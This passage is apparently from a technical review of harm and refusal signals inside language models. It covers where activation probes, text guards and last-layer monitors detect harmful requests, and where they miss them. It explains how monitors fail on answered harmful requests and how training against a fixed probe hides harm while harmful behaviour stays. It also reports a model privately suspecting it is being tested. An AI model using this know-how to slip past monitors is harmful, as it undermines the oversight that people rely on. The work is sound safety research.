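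The models with the harmful history had slightly more such words, and the difference was clearest in the middle and later layers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the gap peaked near the middle at about one extra word for every four lists. In one example, "phishing" appeared in 5 of the 72 lists for a prompt about deception. These small differences may matter because the same models also tended to lose their refusals faster when the researchers trained them on harmful answers again.

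When Yang and colleagues applied the output matrix directly, without the lens, the average gap fell from 0.121 to 0.052 words per list in the 4-billion-parameter model and vanished in the smallest one. The dangerous ideas were therefore easier to detect from their likely effect on later processing than from their direct effect on the logits, which would be expected if they act mostly through later components. The study's main measure stops 90% of the way through each model, so it can't show whether the gap persists to the last layer.

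### Readable and used

A probe can read a signal that the model never uses, so the layer where the harm signal is easiest to read may not be the layer where it affects refusal.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) compared the harm signal's readability with the model's use of it in Llama 3.2 3B, a 28-layer chat model. At each layer they computed a difference-of-means direction, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. They measured readability as the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction, in standard deviations. To test use, they subtracted the direction while the model read 16 harmful prompts and added it while the model read 16 harmless ones.

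| Layer | Separation | Harmful prompts still refused after subtracting | Harmless prompts refused after adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.31 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| 7 | 2.49 | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 9 | 2.42 | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The direction at layer 7 best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model still refused more than half of the harmful prompts after it was subtracted. Subtracting the direction at layer 10 removed every refusal, and adding it made the model refuse nearly every harmless prompt. Habibi and colleagues conclude that the layer 7 direction only correlates with harm, while refusal is determined at layer 10.

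The first half of that conclusion is too strong, since adding the direction at layer 7 still made the model refuse 13 harmless prompts. The difference in readability is also tiny. If the scores are normally distributed, separations of 2.49 and 2.39 correspond to ranking about 96.1% and 95.4% of pairs correctly. The researchers also subtracted 2.1 times the activation's component along the direction, which reverses the component, whereas an ordinary ablation sets it to zero.

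The comparison between layers 6 and 8 is more convincing. Both layers separate the prompts equally well, but adding the direction caused 14 refusals at layer 6 and none at layer 8. Even with only sixteen prompts, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Whatever the reason, how well a layer separated the prompts did not predict whether adding the direction there would cause refusals. Similarly, in the recurrent models mentioned at the start, a probe could read information that the later computation could not use.

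A harm signal is a leftover if a probe can find it at the last layer but it has no effect on the next-token scores. A monitor can use a leftover to detect harm in a request that the model is about to answer. But the leftover may be fragile, and if fine-tuning removes it, the model's behaviour will not show that it is gone. Removing a middle-layer signal that causes refusals would be easier to notice, because the model would refuse less.

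Some evidence suggests that harm signals survive further training. In four model families, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared a base model with two successors, one trained for reasoning and one for chat. The training rotated the harm direction by up to 35 degrees, but probes fitted to the base model worked about as well on the successors. This is encouraging for probes in general, although a signal that the model uses may well be more durable than one it no longer uses.

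### How large the loss is, and where nobody has measured it

A probe that reads the whole final vector loses between half a point and two points, according to the best available estimates, which come from open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A developer could accept that loss if the last layer is much easier to reach. The small loss also weakens the argument that a final-layer monitor must miss the harm signal when harm leads to refusal indirectly. A monitor that reduces the final vector to a few numbers, such as the trend in entropy or the difference between two logits, can lose almost all of the signal, though the loss varies widely, for example between Qwen and Gemma.

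Those small losses are averages over mixed test sets, but the most important cases for monitoring are harmful requests that the model accepts. In those cases, a probe at the last layer can't detect harm by detecting refusal. Li and Harris found such cases in their layer-skipping model, but the probe that flagged them was well before the last layer. Zhao and colleagues showed that activations change from reflecting harm to reflecting refusal over the last few tokens of a prompt, and a similar change could happen over the last few layers. In the Phi-3 study of requests disguised as film scripts, the estimated probability of harm was close to zero by the output. If prompts like these made up a small part of the test set, an average loss of two points could include a much larger loss on them.

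No published study seems to report the accuracy of harm probes at every layer of a frontier model. Larger models have wider residual streams, which leave more room for signals from earlier layers to persist, but they also have more layers that can overwrite those signals. Results from small models could therefore overestimate or underestimate how readable the harm signal is at the final layer of a larger one. A company with access to the activations could test this with few resources by collecting harmful requests that its model answered and harmless requests that resemble them, then fitting probes at every layer, both on the words of the request and just before the reply.

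## What monitors miss when they read only the final layer

On average, a probe on the last layer's full vector is nearly as accurate as one in the middle of the model. But some last-layer monitors use much less than the full vector. A monitor that only adds up how strongly the model's components push towards words of refusal may show nothing unusual on a harmful request that a last-layer probe would flag.

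### What each kind of monitor reads

The table lists six designs and what each would miss if harm features work mainly by activating other features.

| What the monitor reads | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Direct contributions to a few chosen logits | Any harm feature that no later feature has turned into a push on those logits |
| The full vector at the last layer | Harm signals that later layers have overwritten |
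| One middle layer | Signals that the model computes after that layer |
| Several layers | Less than any one of those layers alone |
| Paths between features | Routes that work by changing where attention heads look, and features that are inactive on the prompt |
| A text description of one layer's activations | Whatever a probe on that layer would miss, plus anything the description leaves out |

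Monitors that read direct contributions are the most likely to miss a safety feature's indirect effects. These include any monitor whose score is the difference between two logits, such as the guard models in *Agent Safety From Within* that failed to distinguish safe from unsafe tool use.

Only a monitor that traces feature paths shows the indirect route itself. But the attribution graphs it relies on are slow to build, so they are better for investigating an alarm than for checking every request.

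### When something holds the refusal feature at zero

In the worked example without the backup, two last-layer monitors can behave differently. Suppose another feature, such as the one for fiction, holds *R* at zero while *H* stays at 4. For the last column, we assume that later layers leave the output of *H* in the residual stream.

| Request | *H* | *R* | Sum of direct contributions | Last-layer probe for *H* |
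|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 3 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Harmful, *R* held at zero | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Harmless | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Harmless, *R* held at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A monitor that adds up direct contributions and raises an alarm above 3 catches the ordinary harmful request but misses the one where *R* is zero, which scores 0.4. A threshold low enough to catch that request would also flag the ordinary harmless request, which scores 2.0. The missing refusal both lets the model answer and keeps the score low, so the monitor misses the harmful requests that the model answers.

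The last-layer probe separates all four cases correctly. *H* contributes only 0.4 to the logits because the output matrix has little weight on *H*'s direction, but a probe has its own weights and can read that direction at full strength. If a later layer had erased what *H* wrote, the probe would read zero on every request, and the contribution of 0.4 would disappear too.

A monitor could instead list each feature's direct contribution separately. It would then show 0.4 for *H* on both harmful requests, which is enough to raise an alarm if someone already knows that *H* matters. Someone who looked only at the largest contributions would probably overlook the 0.4 next to the 6.0 from *R*.

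A monitor that reads *H* and *R* separately can flag cases where the model has detected harm but is about to answer anyway (*H* is 4 and *R* is 0). *H* alone can't identify these cases, because it is also 4 when the model refuses. On the disguised requests that Yeo and colleagues studied, this monitor would have worked better for Llama, where the harm features stayed mostly active, than for Gemma.

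### When the signal is on an earlier token

A harm signal can affect the reply without appearing in any final-layer vector. For example, a 32-layer model might read a request in which the word "bomb" appears several tokens before the reply begins.

| Layer | At the word "bomb" | At the last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The model writes *H* at strength 4 | No harm signal yet |
| 15 | *H* is still 4 | An attention head copies the signal from "bomb" |
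| 20 | Later layers have overwritten *H* | The copied signal feeds *R* |
| 32 | Only information for predicting the word after "bomb" | The output of *R*, if *R* is active |

A monitor that reads only the last layer detects nothing at "bomb". At the last token, it detects a refusal if *R* is active. If something holds *R* at zero, the monitor detects evidence of harm there only if the copied signal persists through another dozen layers.

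When a prompt contains the word "bomb", later tokens read what the earlier layers wrote at that word, but never its final vector. To save time, models store what they compute from the earlier layers' output and reuse it for every word of the reply, so a signal from the middle layers at "bomb" can influence a long answer throughout. A monitor that saves only the final vectors therefore has no record of what later tokens read.

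A language model's architecture allows a monitor that reads only the final layer to miss safety-relevant information present in earlier layers, but it is unclear how often this happens. The evidence is better for the related problem of reading too few tokens. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that probes reading only a prompt's last token can miss harm that the same probes detect at earlier tokens.

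### Refused requests and answered requests

Both examples assume that *H* stays strong on requests that the model answers. If that were generally true, moving the monitor to an earlier layer would solve most of the problem. Karne (2026) tested monitors on these requests in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared three versions of each, which asked for the same thing but differed in how openly they stated the aim. Two language models and two human annotators checked that the intent had not changed. Gemma 4 31B then replied to each version eight times, and Karne counted a version as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 of the most explicit versions, 71 of the middle ones and 340 of the least explicit.

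Seven monitors scored the same requests. Four were text guards, language models that classify the text without seeing Gemma's activations. Two were probes on Gemma's activations. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares those activations with averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless user prompts. The table gives the results for the least explicit versions of the requests, of which Gemma refused 307 and answered 340.

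| Monitor | Reads | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones. The internal monitors caught them about three times as often, a wider gap than for any text guard except Llama Guard 3. AUROC, the usual accuracy measure, does not show this problem. The internal monitors had respectable-looking AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.92 on the same versions.

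This seems to happen because the harm signal itself is weak on the requests the model answers. Karne measured the signal along a harm direction in Gemma's activations, in standard deviations among harmless prompts. Answered requests averaged 1.2 to 1.5, depending on the wording, while refused ones averaged 3.1 to 4.9. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1. Even with a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of harmless prompts, half of the answered requests in the least explicit group stayed below it, compared with 14% of the refused ones.

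In the worked example, this corresponds to *H* falling from 4 to 1. *R* then falls from 3 to 1.5 and the preference for refusing from 6.4 to 3.1, although nothing is suppressing *R*. Even a probe that reads *H* perfectly detects only a quarter of the usual signal. Reading an earlier layer helps when the model recognises harm and something later blocks the refusal, but much less when recognition is weak to begin with.

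The answered requests may be less harmful, but that can explain only a small part of the gap. Karne checked the 344 requests that the model refused in the most explicit version and answered in another. For 86% of them, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

The study doesn't compare a last-layer probe with a deeper one. Karne chose the probes' layers using training data, and Latent Guard averages over a band of layers. A monitor that watched only for signs of refusal would presumably catch very few of the answered requests. Catching 21 to 24% of them is therefore an improvement, though a much smaller one than the suppressed-refusal example suggests.

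Combining monitors also helped little. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests. When Karne held the overall false alarm rate at 1%, no pair in which either monitor could raise the alarm did better. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133 requests. A combination of all seven missed 184. The monitors tended to miss the same requests, and each added monitor uses up part of the allowance for false alarms.

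Better training data made more difference. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a text guard, on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness. On requests outside the training set, it then caught 89% of those that were answered, up from 24%. The same data might help a linear probe less, because a probe has far fewer weights than Qwen3Guard, which has billions.

Another option is to make the model's own judgement easier to read. *Prompted to Discriminate* adds a short instruction after the input asking the model to classify it, then applies a probe. This consistently improved detection, even when the instruction offered the options A and B without saying what they meant. Naming the real criterion improved precision at low false-alarm rates. Because the instruction makes the next word depend on the classification, it might be especially useful for a last-layer probe, although the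 paper's probes read an earlier layer.

### Probes in deployed systems

All seven monitors in Karne's study judged the request before the model replied. A monitor that also reads the reply has a second chance to detect harm, because a harmful answer may be much more explicit than the request that produced it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every layer while the model processes the request and writes its reply. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score combines the two, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the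 probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested how many layers the probe needs, using about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the company's safeguards. When the probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes on fewer layers always did worse. This is good evidence for reading several layers, and Jiao and colleagues also found a gain from combining layers. But a probe on more layers also has more weights to adjust, so the result doesn't show which depths carry the extra information.

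*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash and read only the user's input. The system accepts requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Consulting the language model about 8% of the time gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers say their findings informed the probes now deployed in Gemini.

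Neither company relies on the last layer alone. Their results don't show whether one middle layer would be enough for Anthropic's purpose or whether more layers would help Google's, since the two systems look for different kinds of misuse in different text. Cyberattacks may be harder to detect because many harmless requests about computer security closely resemble harmful ones.

OpenAI uses activation probes to watch its own AI agents for misconduct. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists these probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. (These layers are stages of review, not layers of the network.) In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire reports probes for a related problem, in which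 a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

### Cost and false alarms

Probes need little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Reading one layer instead of the 46 they assume would reduce the probe's total to about 8,000 operations, but that reduction is trivial next to the roughly 54 billion operations the model itself performs per token. The amount of computation is therefore no reason to restrict a probe to the last layer, although collecting activations from every layer may complicate the software.

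Anthropic's figures show how much a probe can save as the first stage of a larger system. The cost column lists costs relative to the company's previous system.

| System | Cost | Queries refused | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
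| Probe on every layer, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

A serious failure here means an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The failure rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 cases, so the differences between the last three systems could easily be due to chance. The difference in cost is not in doubt. The system with the probe refused slightly more queries than the two before it, and the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Some of the refused queries must have been harmful, so the share of traffic refused by mistake is lower than the figures in the table.

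Small differences in these rates matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A monitor that catches 22% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest would produce 220 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Refusing every flagged request would be unacceptable, but a second, more expensive monitor could check them all. This is why both companies use a probe to decide which requests need a closer look.

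Monitors that read every token have more chances to raise a false alarm. When Doda scored each prompt by its most suspicious token, the probes flagged every jailbreak but also flagged every prompt in a set of harmless ones chosen to resemble harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem in Anthropic's probe by training it on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so one stray high score is not enough to raise an alarm.

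Averaging a probe's scores over the whole text can hide a short passage that scores high. If ten consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 4,990 score zero, the average is 0.01. Kramár and colleagues instead use a probe that averages over short windows, ten tokens long by default, and reports the highest average, here 5. Probes designed this way worked better on long inputs, despite being trained only on short ones, but they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

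### When training changes the signal

A probe can also become unreliable because the model changes. The risk is greatest when developers use the probe's score to train the model, since training then rewards any change that lowers the score, whether or not the behaviour improves.

A probe can still detect harm after the harm direction rotates moderately, as with the 35-degree rotation in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Suppose a probe reads a harm signal of 4 and raises an alarm above 3. After a 35-degree rotation, it would read about 3.3 and still raise the alarm. After 60 degrees, it would read 2 and miss the harm, while a probe fitted to the changed model would again read 4.

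*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares training against a fixed probe with training against a probe that the researchers kept updating. They fitted harm probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies, then trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, both of which readily complied with harmful requests. With a fixed probe, the models' activations soon moved to the side the probe classed as harmless, but the models kept much of their harmful behaviour. With an updated probe, harmful behaviour fell substantially and general ability changed little.

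After training, a newly fitted probe detected harm about as well as a probe on the original model. The same was true of dishonesty in a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B. The signal therefore remained in the model, even where the old probe was no longer reliable.

A monitor also shouldn't treat refusal as the only sign of safety. The trained Llama rarely refused harmful requests and often interpreted them as harmless ones instead. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it explained that "bomb" can mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A monitor that reads only the direct push towards words of refusal would find almost none in this response, just as it would if the model had given real instructions.

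*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines why an old probe fails. Training can lower a probe's score by changing what the model writes or by changing how the model represents the same text. The researchers blocked the second kind of change by stopping the training signal from passing through the probe's score into the activations, and the original probe remained largely reliable. Letting the signal through made the probe for reward hacking much worse, even though the cheating itself had decreased.

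A newly fitted linear probe recovered the signal in most of their experiments, which covered image models as well as language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues describe three ways in which the original probe can lose it:

- The concept moves to a different direction, where a new linear probe can find it.
- Training erases the concept from that layer, so no probe there can read it, although it may still be present at another layer.
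- The concept remains in a form that a linear probe can't read.

As an example of a nonlinear form, suppose harmful prompts score either +2 or −2 along some direction, equally often, while harmless prompts score zero. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe can't separate them along that direction. A probe that squares the score gets 4 for harmful prompts and zero for harmless ones. Fel and colleagues found something similar in their image models, where a probe using squared terms could recover a concept that a linear probe no longer detected.

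Researchers also tried reading harm from a frozen copy of the original model. Because the copy doesn't change during training, the model being trained can lower its harm score only by writing different text. At the same level of general ability, this method produced less harmful behaviour than the continuously updated probes they tested, and it left harm easier to detect in the trained model.

After a company trains a model against internal signals, fewer alarms from the old probe could mean that the model has become safer or that the probe has stopped working. The company should therefore refit its probes after training and test them on labelled examples of harmful behaviour.

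### Activations translated into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a way to read activations without anyone choosing in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

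This objective doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text and then discourage descriptions that drift too far from normal language. The trained systems recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions may therefore leave out up to 40% of it, and the missing part could include a weak harm signal.

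Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things that its output doesn't show. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such descriptions suggested Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never wrote that it suspected anything. The researchers can't check these suspicions directly, but the measured rate fell when they made the test material more realistic.

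A description of a model's activations may concern information that the model never uses, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the description at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended its line to fit the edited description about half the time, which is good evidence that at least part of the description concerned something that affected the output.

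These systems read a single layer, somewhat past the middle of the model, so they can miss information that is clearer in other layers. The researchers suggest this as one reason their rhyme edit often failed. The descriptions also contain false details. For example, a description of text about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. General themes and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than details. Anthropic tries to confirm important findings by other methods.

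The compute required is a larger obstacle to routine monitoring. Each description is hundreds of tokens long and explains one activation at one token. At 300 tokens per description, describing one activation at every token of a 1,000-token conversation would mean generating 300,000 tokens with a model as large as the one being monitored. Anthropic calls this impractical for long transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training.

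By December 2026, some of Anthropic's working monitors were built on tools that turn activations into text, but according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, these tools are not reliable enough to serve as the main defence. Lindsey explains that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

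Using a probe to choose which activations to translate would take less computation. If the probe picked out the ten most suspicious tokens in a conversation, describing them would take about 3,000 tokens instead of 300,000. A reviewer could then see whether the probe had flagged a dangerous request or a harmless one on the same subject. But the reviewer would still miss any conversation in which the probe flagged nothing, including many where the model answers a harmful request because it detects the harm only weakly.
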